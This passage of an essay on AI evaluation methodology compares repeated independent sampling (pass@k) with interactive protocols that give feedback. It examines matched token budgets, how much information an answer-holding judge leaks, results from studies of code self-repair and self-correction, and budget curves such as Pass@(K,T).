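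Marking was much more reliable on Humanity's Last Exam, where the judge accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect submissions in a check. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that such mistakes could inflate the result of ten runs by at most 0.5%. Their estimate treats each run as a single submission, but the runs they checked averaged about ten submissions each. The worst case for ten runs is therefore closer to 5%, still far too small to explain a 19-point gain.

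### Equal caps, unequal spending

The budgets are upper limits, and most runs stopped well before reaching them. If a model made three or more equivalent submissions in a row, the software ended the run. On FrontierMath, the model could run code between these submissions without resetting the count, but on the other benchmarks any tool use reset it.

| Benchmark | No feedback: repeated an answer | No feedback: out of tokens | Feedback: solved | Feedback: repeated an answer | Feedback: out of tokens |
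|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 98.1% | 1.9% | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% |
| HealthBench Hard | 100% | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| FrontierMath | 94.2% | 5.8% | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 92.1% | 7.9% | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |
| TerminalBench | 65.5% | 34.5% | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |

The zero for HealthBench means only that no reply ever earned full marks.

About 3% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam used all five million tokens. A run that gets stuck after 400,000 tokens doesn't benefit from a limit of five million, but ten runs of that length fit within the limit and use four million tokens. The scores of 0.417 and 0.606 were therefore obtained under the same limit, but the runs behind them probably used very different numbers of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tabulate why runs stopped but not how many tokens each split used, so the size of the difference is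 unclear.

The result is still useful to someone with a budget of five million tokens. If a run has begun repeating itself, starting a fresh run is better than leaving the remaining tokens unused. But the result doesn't show that ten runs get more correct answers per token.

The crossover at 219,000 tokens is better evidence on that point, because fewer of the single runs would have stopped by then. Some probably had stopped, so the crossover at equal token use would come later. At the full budget, TerminalBench is the closest to an equal comparison, since about a quarter of its runs ran out of tokens, and ten runs led by 6.3 points there.

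### A verdict after each submission

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much a model gains from resubmitting within one run. The table shows how many percentage points success rose from the first submission to the best level the models reached.

| Benchmark | No feedback | Oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 |
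| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback had a statistically clear effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, the models could already test much of their work by running code, which probably made the feedback less useful.

On Humanity's Last Exam, about 24% of first submissions were correct in both conditions. Of the runs that began with a wrong answer, about a third later reached a correct one with feedback, and about an eighth did without it. The verdict gives no hint about the right answer, so it mainly stops the model from settling on a wrong one. Successful runs took slightly more submissions with feedback than without it, which fits this explanation because the model kept searching on questions it would otherwise have abandoned.

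The same benchmark therefore shows large benefits from feedback and from fresh starts. Both help a model avoid repeating an answer.

### Why the mathematics result can still hold

Yue and colleagues found a clear advantage for interaction on mathematics problems from the same exam, but at much smaller budgets. Their longest runs, those of Qwen3-max, averaged 15,803 tokens, whereas McFadyen and colleagues set a cap of five million and also counted input tokens. If the earlier estimate of 97,000 input tokens for Qwen3-max is right, its runs used about 113,000 tokens in total. That is roughly half of the 219,000 at which ten runs overtook one in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, so a single run did better at that size in both experiments.

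The comparison is rough because the crossover is an average over other models and questions from many subjects. It also compares one run with exactly ten, whereas Yue and colleagues gave their baselines between one and eight attempts.

The experiments differ more in what they compared. The independent attempts in the mathematics experiment received no feedback. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long iterative run with ten shorter iterative runs, and a judge marked the submissions in half of them. Their result shows how to divide a budget among runs, but provides very little evidence about whether the runs should be interactive.

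Reproducing the mathematics comparison on their data would require counting only the first submission of each run and comparing several of these with one run with feedback. The published averages are not enough to determine which would solve more questions. If every question had a 24% chance of a correct first submission, three submissions would solve 56% of the questions, more than the 49.5% for a full run with feedback. But if the models always solved the same 24% of the questions and never solved the rest, extra attempts would add nothing.

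The feedback differed as well, since McFadyen and colleagues gave a verdict only on submissions and not on intermediate claims.

### Earlier experiments with code

Researchers who compared program repair with sampling in 2023 and 2024 often found that repair was not worth the tokens it used. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* covered Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. The model wrote several programs, then explained what was wrong with each failing one and wrote a repair.

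The main comparison in that paper counted programs, so the explanations cost nothing. An appendix corrects this with a measure called pass@t:

$$\text{pass@}t=\Pr(\text{at least one program passes})\quad\text{at}\quad t=\mathbb{E}[\text{tokens generated}] .$$

The evaluator chooses k in advance for pass@k, but for pass@t measures the token count along with the success rate. The researchers compared each repair score with the sampling score at the same number of tokens, and interpolated when that number fell between the token counts for whole numbers of programs. This avoids the rounding error in the closest-budget rule.

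Measuring the budget in tokens gave similar results to counting programs. Repair helped GPT-4 on APPS and the two weaker models on HumanEval, but for the weaker models on APPS it mostly did no better than independent sampling. The researchers also tried working through one program and its repairs at a time, stopping at the first success. Repair looked somewhat less useful in that setup, especially when the initial programs often passed without it.

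Zheng and colleagues used harder problems from programming competitions. With Llama 3.1 70B, pass@10 kept rising as they allowed more turns. But pass n@k, which fixes the number of programs, was highest with three turns when the model could write 100 programs and submit ten. A hundred programs are enough for 33 runs of three turns but only ten runs of ten turns, so more repairs per run leave fewer independent attempts.

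In a smaller test, each model wrote three programs and submitted the one that did best on the public examples. The last column gives the results with added prompts that make the model reason about the problem.

| Model | Three independent programs | Three-turn run | Three-turn run with reasoning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 23.1% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.3% | 29.5% | 31.5% |
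| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.9% | 35.4% | 40.1% |

GPT-4o was the only model whose score fell with plain repair, and adding reasoning prompts turned that loss into a gain. But the budget is measured in programs, so it does not include the extra reasoning text. GPT-4o scored 29.0% on independent programs with reasoning prompts, so the three-turn run leads by only 2.5 points, or about four of the 165 problems, when both use those prompts. The temperature was only 0.2, which puts independent sampling at a disadvantage.

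Repair does better in later experiments, such as Li and Shi's. Arimbur reports that repair raised the HumanEval scores of all seven models tested by at least 4.9 points. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, improved from 86.6% to 96.3%.

However, these gains are measured only against the first program. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73.2% to 90.2%, but its starting score was low partly because its reasoning text sometimes interfered with extracting the code. Another independent attempt might also have avoided that problem. The newer work shows that models have become better at using error messages, but it is less clear how often this beats sampling at equal token use.

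### When a fresh start is worth more

Suppose that F(t) is the probability that a new run solves a particular problem within t tokens. After a run has failed for t tokens, the model can spend another c tokens on continuing or on starting again. Starting again is better when

$$F(c)>\frac{F(t+c)-F(t)}{1-F(t)} .$$

If a run succeeds 20% of the time within 50,000 tokens and 30% of the time within 100,000, then a run that hasn't succeeded after 50,000 tokens has a 12.5% chance of succeeding in the next 50,000, while a new run with the same number of tokens has a 20% chance. If the success rate within 100,000 tokens is 50% instead, continuing has a 37.5% chance and is better than restarting.

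Restarting works better when attempts are short, because F(c) is already high for a small c. Ten runs overtook one on HealthBench when each run had about 2,300 tokens, whereas on FrontierMath each run needed close to a million.

Fresh attempts also have to differ from one another to be useful. In the self-repair experiments, the model usually did better by writing more first programs than by writing more repairs of each. Zheng and colleagues found that detailed error reports made successive programs more alike. The model then kept patching one approach, which helps with a small bug but is bad if the approach is wrong. Simple feedback, such as pass or fail, worked best for most of their models.

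Training can reduce this problem. After Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on its own successful three-turn runs, its successive programs differed more from one another. Before training, a three-turn run and three independent programs both scored 24.1% at a temperature of 1. Afterwards, the three-turn run scored 29.7% and the independent programs scored 26.2%.

Weak feedback makes continuing an attempt less valuable. In the self-repair experiments, 16 people, nearly all graduate students, explained the faults in 40 failing programs written by GPT-4. The model's repairs passed 52.6% of the time with these explanations and 33.3% of the time with its own. On competition problems, the rates were 14.7% and 3.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, and the human ones in seven of 80. A stronger model can help in the same way. On HumanEval, 9.1% of Code Llama's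 repairs passed when it explained its own errors and 39.3% when GPT-4 explained them. A fair comparison with sampling would have to count that outside help.

### Poor use of dialogue

More turns can also fail to help because models converse badly. Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MT-PINGEVAL* with games in which two players see different information and must combine it by talking. In one, each player sees a position from the same chess match, and the two must work out which position came earlier. In another, one player describes a picture and the other picks it out from a set.

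Eisenstein and colleagues gave each player 128 tokens for the whole conversation and divided them over a total of 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. Players could in principle spread a two-turn exchange over more turns without losing anything, so additional turns should never lower the score, and should raise it if the players ask useful questions.

In most cases, the score stayed flat or fell as the number of turns rose. On questions about a pair of images, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning went from 61.5% at two turns to 58.8% at 16. Without reasoning, it improved from 53.2% to 59.3%. With more turns, every model got worse at picking out pictures. Newer Gemini models showed similar trends.

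In the picture games, independent attempts won mainly because players in the many-turn games answered too soon. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had 16 turns to identify a photograph, it used fewer than four on average, although players were instructed in the prompt to keep talking until they were sure. Again, only the token limits were equal, since players in the many-turn games left more of their tokens unused.

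In a game where two players must find the one person on both their lists, scores rose with the number of turns. But the players mostly just guessed one person per turn. With 16 turns, a program that proposed people at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning.

The baseline in these games is a short conversation, not a set of independent attempts, so the results are not evidence for pass@k. The token limit excludes private reasoning, so Eisenstein and colleagues matched communication but not computation. Still, the results show that a model can fail to ask for useful information that is available to it. In an earlier study with the same photographs, pairs of people succeeded 86% to 91% of the time and used only about 60 tokens per conversation. They had more pictures to choose from than the models did, but they spoke aloud and had no limit on turns.

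## Whether the gap measures the model or the judge's help

Yue and colleagues conclude that repeated sampling can underestimate practical capability. The argument behind this has three premises:

- The two protocols use about the same number of tokens.
- They test the same ability.
- Models score higher when they interact.

Models scored higher on the 52 problems when they interacted, and the token budgets were roughly equal for most of the six models, although the counts for Grok-4.1-fast and GPT-5-mini are doubtful. It is much less clear that both protocols test the same ability, because only the interactive one gives the model help from a judge that has the answer.

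### Equal tokens, unequal information

The judge has four possible replies to a question, so each reply carries at most 2 bits of information, and twenty rounds carry at most 40. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. The real total is lower, partly because the judge marks submissions only as correct or incorrect. A reply also carries less information if the player can predict it. If the player correctly expects "yes" with 90% probability and "no" with 10%, the reply carries 0.47 bits on average.

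The model receives no information during an independent attempt. The evaluator uses the answer key afterwards to check whether any attempt was right, but picking one attempt out of eight takes at most 3 bits of information. For Grok-4.1-fast, k* = 1, so there is only one attempt and no selection.

Suppose the answer to a problem is a whole number from 1 to 524,288, and the player has 20 rounds. The player asks the judge whether the answer is greater than 262,144, then keeps halving the range. After 19 questions only one number is left, and the player submits it in round 20. The player has solved the problem without reading it. A program that guesses once at random has a 1 in 524,288 chance of being right.

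The same method would work on the problem about Caesar's message. The message has to be shorter than the 10,000 characters on the sheet, so 14 questions are enough to find the answer, 5,904. Yue and colleagues intended the questions for intermediate claims, such as a lemma or a derived equation. A judge might call a question about the size of the answer irrelevant, but they describe no rule against asking one.

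The published run about lists of numbers wasn't a search of this kind, although the judge did confirm the key rule just before the player submitted its answer. The player could have tossed a coin for each of the judge's six replies instead of asking. It would have guessed all six correctly once in 64 runs, and then reached the same answer. In general, if a player succeeds with probability p after at most m yes/no replies, a player that guesses the replies succeeds with probability at least

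$$\frac{p}{2^m} .$$

Six one-word replies can therefore help as much as 64 runs without a judge, but they help less if the model can check some of the claims itself. In that run, one small example refutes the first four rules. A model that tried this example would have had to guess only the other two replies, and would have guessed both correctly in one run out of four.

The count of bits also supports the view that the gap measures the model. Grok-4.1-fast needed about eight or nine rounds for the problems it solved. Eight yes/no replies can distinguish at most 256 possibilities, which isn't enough to find a formula or a large number without other information. The model must have worked out much of the answer itself or chosen claims that were worth checking. Kimi-k2 had the same judge and the same 20 rounds but failed on 34 of the 52 problems.

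Interactive players can also submit several answers, which helps them even if they ask no questions. If a model has narrowed a problem down to five equally likely answers, an interactive player can try each one and is certain to succeed within five rounds, while a single independent attempt has a 20% chance. Short submissions use few tokens, so they barely count under the closest-budget rule. In the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, resubmitting answers on Humanity's Last Exam also helped far more when the model learned whether each answer was right.

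### Is using feedback a separate ability?

The situation puzzles show how much the two protocols can differ. In one of them, a rude schoolboy knocks a man down and taunts him, and the man is delighted. The answer is that the boy asked the man which class he was in, and the man, who was nearly 30, was pleased to look so young. Because the story leaves out the boy's words, a model could write a hundred sensible explanations and miss this one, so the zero scores without questions don't measure how well the models reason. In mathematics, where the problem statement determines the answer, a failed attempt is evidence that the model couldn't find it with the tokens it had.

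Yue and colleagues would reply that choosing good questions and using the answers is a real ability, and that pass@k leaves it out. More recent work supports them. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model solves a task within K attempts when it gets feedback after each failure. Across 26 pairs of a model and a benchmark, final scores under this protocol and under pass@5 correlated at 0.68. But the gains from the second to the fifth attempt correlated at −0.08, so models that gained a lot from fresh attempts didn't tend to gain a lot from feedback. With only 26 pairs, a true correlation of 0.3 between the gains is still plausible.

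Yen and colleagues also tested whether the difference matters when choosing a model. They ranked four models on ten programming tasks from HumanEval Pro, a harder version of HumanEval, then ran the top model on new tasks, giving it details of the tests it failed. When they ranked the models by pass@5, the chosen model solved 70.8% of the new tasks within five attempts. When they ranked them by success within three attempts with feedback, the chosen model solved 96.8%, and the ranking cost $0.81 instead of $1.02. This is good evidence that pass@k can be a poor predictor of how well a model works with feedback, though it comes from only four models and 40 tasks, and the feedback revealed some of the tests that determined the score.

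Results on another benchmark, AdvancedIF, fit the view that feedback can account for much of a model's success. AdvancedIF tests whether models follow complicated instructions, and the feedback listed which requirements the answer had met. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 33.3 points under pass@5 to 6.7 points with feedback. A model that is told which instruction it missed may need little skill to fix the answer. On HumanEval Pro, the gap grew from 10.8 to 51.7 points, so the models there differed greatly in how well they used the feedback.

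*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with 1 to 120 billion parameters. Each model acted both as a student, which attempts a problem up to ten times, and as a teacher, which comments on each wrong answer. Depending on the benchmark, differences between students explained 77% to 97% of the variation in how much a pair improved, while differences between teachers explained 1% to 12%. A student's score on its first attempt did not reliably predict how much it would improve. However, the teachers didn't have the answers, so the result doesn't show how much a judge with the answer would add.

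### When a judge is realistic

Many people who use models can give them feedback. A programmer can run tests, an engineer can run simulations, and a researcher may have colleagues who can spot a mistake. McFadyen and colleagues think verdicts on correctness are most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or checking a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning.

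Hard mathematics is somewhere in between. A proof checker will verify a lemma only if the model supplies a proof, whereas the judge in the list problem confirmed a rule that the player had only guessed. But a short program could have helped nearly as much as the judge. For n = 3 and k = 3, there are 35 starting lists and 27 ways to choose the three days' moves, so the program has to try 945 combinations. It would find the eight impossible lists and make the correct rule fairly easy to see. A model with access to such a program could have done without the judge, provided it ran the program.

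A judge that has the full solution is harder to justify as a model of practical work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, point out that someone who has the correct answer has little reason to ask a language model for it. A teacher guiding a student is one exception, but the teacher isn't trying to find the answer.

### What "underestimate" means

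A score can be too low only relative to the quantity it is meant to measure. Let C(F, B) be the probability that a model solves a problem with feedback F and a token budget B. The interactive score estimates C(judge, B), while pass@k estimates the model's success rate without feedback when it splits the same budget into k attempts.

The experiment supports the claim that pass@k is lower than C(judge, B) on these problems, which is useful to anyone who can provide similar feedback. It doesn't show that pass@k is lower than C(none, B), the best the model can do alone, because no model in the comparison tried another way of working alone. It also doesn't establish C(tests, B) or C(colleague, B), which could be close to either score. "Practical capability" could refer to any of these quantities, and Yue and colleagues measured C(judge, B), which has the best-informed helper.

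### Extra tries and the content of feedback

Researchers had already found that a small amount of help from an answer key could look like self-correction. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. The questions included school mathematics problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice questions from CommonSenseQA. In one condition, the process stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the answer key, while in the other the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

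| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, stopped by the answer key | Two rounds, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The answer key only kept the model from replacing a right answer and made it try again after a wrong one, with no hint about what was wrong. On CommonSenseQA, this alone could produce most or all of the improvement. Each question has five options, so after a wrong first answer, two different random guesses among the remaining four will include the right one half the time. Adding these guesses to GPT-3.5's first answers would raise its score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the answer key. For GPT-4, the same method would give 91%, which is higher than GPT-4 scored with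 the same two rounds.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by choosing tasks with many possible answers. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 had to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it had to give connected points different colours. In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to stack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld was the same task with the words disguised. A program checked each answer perfectly, and GPT-4 had up to 15 tries at each of 100 problems per task. In the feedback conditions, the prompt included all of GPT-4's earlier tries.

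| Task | One attempt | Told only that it was wrong | Told the first error | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. This fits three of the tasks well, but on Blocksworld, naming the first error helped far more than saying only whether the answer was correct, and it beat 25 fresh attempts by 15 points. A fair comparison would use 15 fresh attempts if only generated tokens count, but if input tokens count too, even 25 may be too few, because over 15 rounds the model reads its earlier tries 105 times in total.

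GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may make better use of feedback. Cupiał and colleagues compared three conditions, each with up to ten attempts. The student revised its work without comments, with its own comments, or with help from the best of the available teachers. The table gives the average improvement over the first attempt, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | No comments | Own comments | Best teacher |
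|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (patterns in coloured grids) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Revising without comments gave between 43% and 56% of the improvement that students made with the best teacher. That share is probably too low, because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best of up to 13 teachers for each student after seeing the results, and some of those teachers probably came out best by luck. Even so, a gap of 16 points on olympiad mathematics is large and suggests that good comments do more than prompt another try.

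They also tested teachers that had the answer, using four models from Google's Gemma 4 family. On the language puzzles, the share of problems solved within ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. On olympiad mathematics, the average accuracy over the ten attempts rose only from 42.8% to 47.5%, and giving the teacher the full solution was no better. This is evidence against the view that a judge who knows the answer to a mathematics problem simply reveals it. But these teachers were told not to reveal the answer and chose what to comment on, whereas Yue and colleagues' judge confirms or rejects whatever claim the player puts to it.

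Some teachers revealed too much. In a check with one student model, another model flagged up to 5% of the teachers' comments as leaks. A student that uses all ten attempts reads nine comments, so if leaks are independent, the chance that it sees at least one leak is up to 37%.

The clearest evidence that the content of feedback matters comes from Yen and colleagues, who used tasks that require specialist knowledge. They took the requirements a model had failed on its first attempt and counted how many it met in its best later attempt.

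| Condition | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Fresh attempts | 36.5% |
| Told only that the attempt failed | 34.4% |
| Comments from a critic without the marking criteria | 36.8% |
| Comments from a critic with the marking criteria | 73.8% |

Only the critic with the marking criteria made a difference. One task, in which the model had to play a strength coach for women and turn down a user from a men's netball team, shows why. DeepSeek V4 Pro turned him down but failed because the criteria required it to give his gender as the reason, and it had mentioned only his team. Nobody could be sure of that requirement without seeing the criteria. But DeepSeek also failed its next four attempts, after feedback had pointed out the omission, so even very specific help was not enough.

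A bare verdict can help a model that can find its own mistakes. On the programming tasks, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 17 to 26 points over pass@5, but changed the scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. In 48% of its revisions, Qwen resubmitted the program that had just failed. Training may help. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports over 8% higher peak performance when five-turn training included explicit feedback prompts.

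### Controls that would separate the explanations

None of these studies repeats the mathematics experiment, so they can't show how much of its gap came from the judge. An evaluator could measure this by running the following conditions on the same problems with the same number of tokens.

| Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The judge marks submissions but answers no questions | Whether confirming intermediate claims adds anything to a verdict |
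| The judge replies "noted" to everything | Whether stopping to ask questions helps by itself |
| The judge says "yes" or "no" at random | Whether the player relies on the replies |
| The player answers its own questions | Whether the model could have checked the claims without help |
| Each independent attempt starts with the questions and replies from an interactive run | Whether the sampler does as well with the same hints |
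| The model makes one longer attempt | Whether a single long try is better than several short ones |

The neutral reply is a better baseline than random replies, because a false "yes" can send the player in the wrong direction. A low score with random replies would show that the replies affect the player, but not that true replies help it. With the neutral reply, the evaluator should still check every submission privately and count the problem as solved if any of them is right. Otherwise the neutral condition would also lose the benefit of several submissions, and the comparison would mix that loss with the loss of the judge's help.

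Giving the sampler the same hints also gives it the player's own work, because the questions contain that work, such as the correct rule in the list problem. One group of attempts should therefore get the questions alone, and another should get the questions with the replies. In the list problem, the evaluator could also leave out the sixth reply to see whether the judge's confirmation made the difference.

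Huang and colleagues show how much this control can matter. In an earlier study, a model had to write a text with 20 to 30 given words, and self-correction raised its coverage from 44% to 67%. But the first prompt hadn't clearly said that the text must include all the words. When Huang and colleagues added this instruction, the first attempt covered 81.8% of them, and self-correction then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

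The evidence on models that check themselves is mixed. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), contrary to Huang and colleagues, reports that models can correct themselves if the temperature is zero and the prompt doesn't suggest that the answer is wrong. But it covers only four models and gives no error bars, and Huang and colleagues found that performance fell at temperature zero too. Yue and colleagues' players ran at temperature zero, so having the player answer its own questions would be a direct test.

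Three of these conditions (verdicts only, neutral replies and one longer attempt) would divide the gap between the interactive score and pass@k into four parts. Let S be the share of problems solved in each condition. Then

$$S_{\text{judge}}-S_{\text{pass@}k}=(S_{\text{judge}}-S_{\text{verdict}})+(S_{\text{verdict}}-S_{\text{neutral}})+(S_{\text{neutral}}-S_{\text{long}})+(S_{\text{long}}-S_{\text{pass@}k}) .$$

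The differences on the right show how much the model gains from replies to its questions, verdicts on its submissions, working in rounds, and making one long attempt instead of several short ones. If most of the gap comes from working in rounds or from the longer attempt, pass@k underestimates what the model can do alone. If most of it comes from replies and verdicts, the gap measures both the judge's help and the model's skill in using it, and separating the two would take further tests.

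Fifty-two problems are too few to reliably detect a difference of five points between two conditions. If the conditions give different results on 15% of the problems, an evaluator needs about 470 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

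## Reporting results without a single matched budget

The closest-budget rule gives each model one value of k, so it compares the protocols at a single budget. A different protocol could win at another budget, or if the same budget were divided differently. An evaluator can check this by varying the number of runs and their length separately, or by plotting scores over a range of budgets.

### Varying runs and steps separately

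*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao et al., 2026) introduced Pass@(K,T), the probability that at least one of K independent runs succeeds when each run may take at most T interaction steps. A step is one action by the model and the reply it gets, such as a search and its result. The evaluator makes a separate set of runs for each T and applies the pass@k estimator to each set. When T = 0, the model receives no outside input and the score is ordinary pass@k.

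Suppose that two models may each use 8,000 tokens per problem, that every step takes 1,000, and that all problems are equally hard. There are four ways to divide the tokens into runs of equal length with 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps:

| Runs (K) | Steps per run (T) | Model A, one run | Model A, Pass@(K,T) | Model B, one run | Model B, Pass@(K,T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 15% | 73% | 2% | 15% |
| 4 | 2 | 25% | 68% | 10% | 34% |
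| 2 | 4 | 35% | 58% | 40% | 64% |
| 1 | 8 | 40% | 40% | 75% | 75% |

Model A scores higher with eight or four runs, and model B scores higher with two or one. If each model uses the division of the budget that suits it best, their scores are almost equal. The four rows also have equal token totals only if reread input is not counted. If input counts in full, one eight-step run uses as many tokens as 36 one-step runs.

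Zhai and colleagues' own data contain a similar reversal. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 100 questions that normally take two searches. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model has to find the director's name and then look up that person. The next table, calculated from their published scores, compares two ways of dividing the same number of permitted searches.

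| Searches permitted in total | Runs with one search each | Runs with up to two searches each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 34% |
| 4 | 49% | 43% |
| 8 | 56% | 51% |
| 16 | 61% | 58% |
| 32 | 65% | 65% |
| 64 | 67% | 72% |

With 64 one-search runs, the model solved 67% of such questions, presumably because it could often guess or remember the missing fact. Zhai and colleagues nevertheless argue that no amount of resampling can replace the second search. In their results for this model, adding runs first gives higher scores until the total reaches about 32 searches, but they recommend raising the limit to two searches first.

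They prove that Pass@(K,T) can't fall as T rises, since a run that succeeds within two searches doesn't need a third. But in their experiment, the same model's single-run success on questions that compare two things fell from 31.6% with up to two searches to 18.6% with up to five. The proof assumes that the model would make the same run under either limit, but a model with searches left may keep searching when it should answer. Evaluators therefore have to measure each limit separately.

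### Rankings that depend on the turn limit

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, used Pass@(K,T) to compare models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful runs. The four benchmarks cover finding a route across a map (FrozenLake), writing programs with test feedback (DeepCoder-MT), calling software tools (BFCL) and querying databases (InterCode-SQL). The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight runs, at a quarter of the turn limit and at the full limit.

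| Benchmark | Full turn limit | Quarter limit, before training | Quarter limit, after | Full limit, before training | Full limit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 10 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| BFCL | 24 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 10 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

Training helped on all four benchmarks with the full turn limit but on none with a quarter of the turns. At the lower limit, the larger Qwen3-8B did worse on all four after training. An evaluator who tested only one limit could have concluded that the training worked or that it was useless, depending on the limit.

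Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but a model can solve any DeepCoder-MT task with its first program, so the turn limit can't explain the result there. Zhu and colleagues found a better explanation by giving both versions of the 4B model the same partly finished tasks. The trained version chose the better next action in only 46.8% of cases on DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% on FrozenLake. After an error, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Training had mainly taught the model to recover from mistakes, which takes extra turns.

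The weakness at short limits was avoidable. When Zhu and colleagues randomly varied the turn limit during training, the 4B model's scores at a quarter of the full limit were 5.8 to 8.9 points higher than with ordinary training, and its scores at the full limit were slightly higher too. With two other training methods, the 4B model already outscored its untrained version on FrozenLake at a quarter of the limit. The reversal therefore depends on the model and training method, and evaluators can't predict it from the turn limit alone.

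### Score-against-compute curves

A full grid is expensive. Zhai and colleagues made 32,000 runs per model for each set of 100 questions. A score-against-compute curve needs only one set of long runs. McFadyen and colleagues record the score s_i that run i eventually earns and the number of tokens κ_i at which it first earns it. The curve at t tokens is then

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t) ,$$

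where the indicator is 1 if the run had earned its score by then and 0 otherwise. If three of five runs first succeed after 20,000, 60,000 and 300,000 tokens, and the other two fail, the curve rises to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 at those points.

A curve built this way can never fall, because a run that succeeds within one budget also counts as a success at every larger budget. It also relies on the assumption that the model would work the same way under a smaller limit. Zhu and colleagues avoided this assumption by making new runs for each limit and stating that limit in the prompt.

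Curves can show that the value of feedback depends on the budget. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on Humanity's Last Exam from 64,000 tokens, a typical published limit, to five million. Scores rose by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it, so the benefit from feedback was about seven points smaller at the typical limit than at five million tokens. On HealthBench, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to ten million added only 0.3 points.

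It is harder to tell whether a curve has levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak if the last doubling of the budget adds less than about 0.3 points, or one point per tenfold increase. On FrontierMath, each model's curve for one feedback condition is based on 60 runs, so one lucky late success adds 1.7 points and can decide whether the curve counts as flat.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends that evaluators report curves, especially when scores may still be rising. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI calls a score only a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test stops. In its main example, AISI measures the length of cybersecurity tasks by how long a skilled person would need, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, this estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to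 14 hours with 50 million.

Most published results don't include even the single budget used. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 preprints, model reports, company posts and leaderboards for the benchmarks in their study. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, 28 omitted the number of submissions per run, and 34 omitted the number of runs per task. Fifty-seven gave no turn limit, but this is less worrying because many of those tests may not have had one.

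### Tokens, money or time

Interaction steps are easy to count but can differ greatly in the number of tokens they use. Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro allow between 50 and 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that these limits correspond to about 473,000 and 16 million tokens, so five times as many turns take about 34 times as many tokens. Much of the increase comes from rereading a longer history.

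Money is the best axis for someone deciding what to buy, but a fixed sum buys more tokens as prices fall. The SWE-Bench Pro paper limited each run to $2. If prices halve, a newer model gets twice as many tokens under that limit and may score higher without being better.

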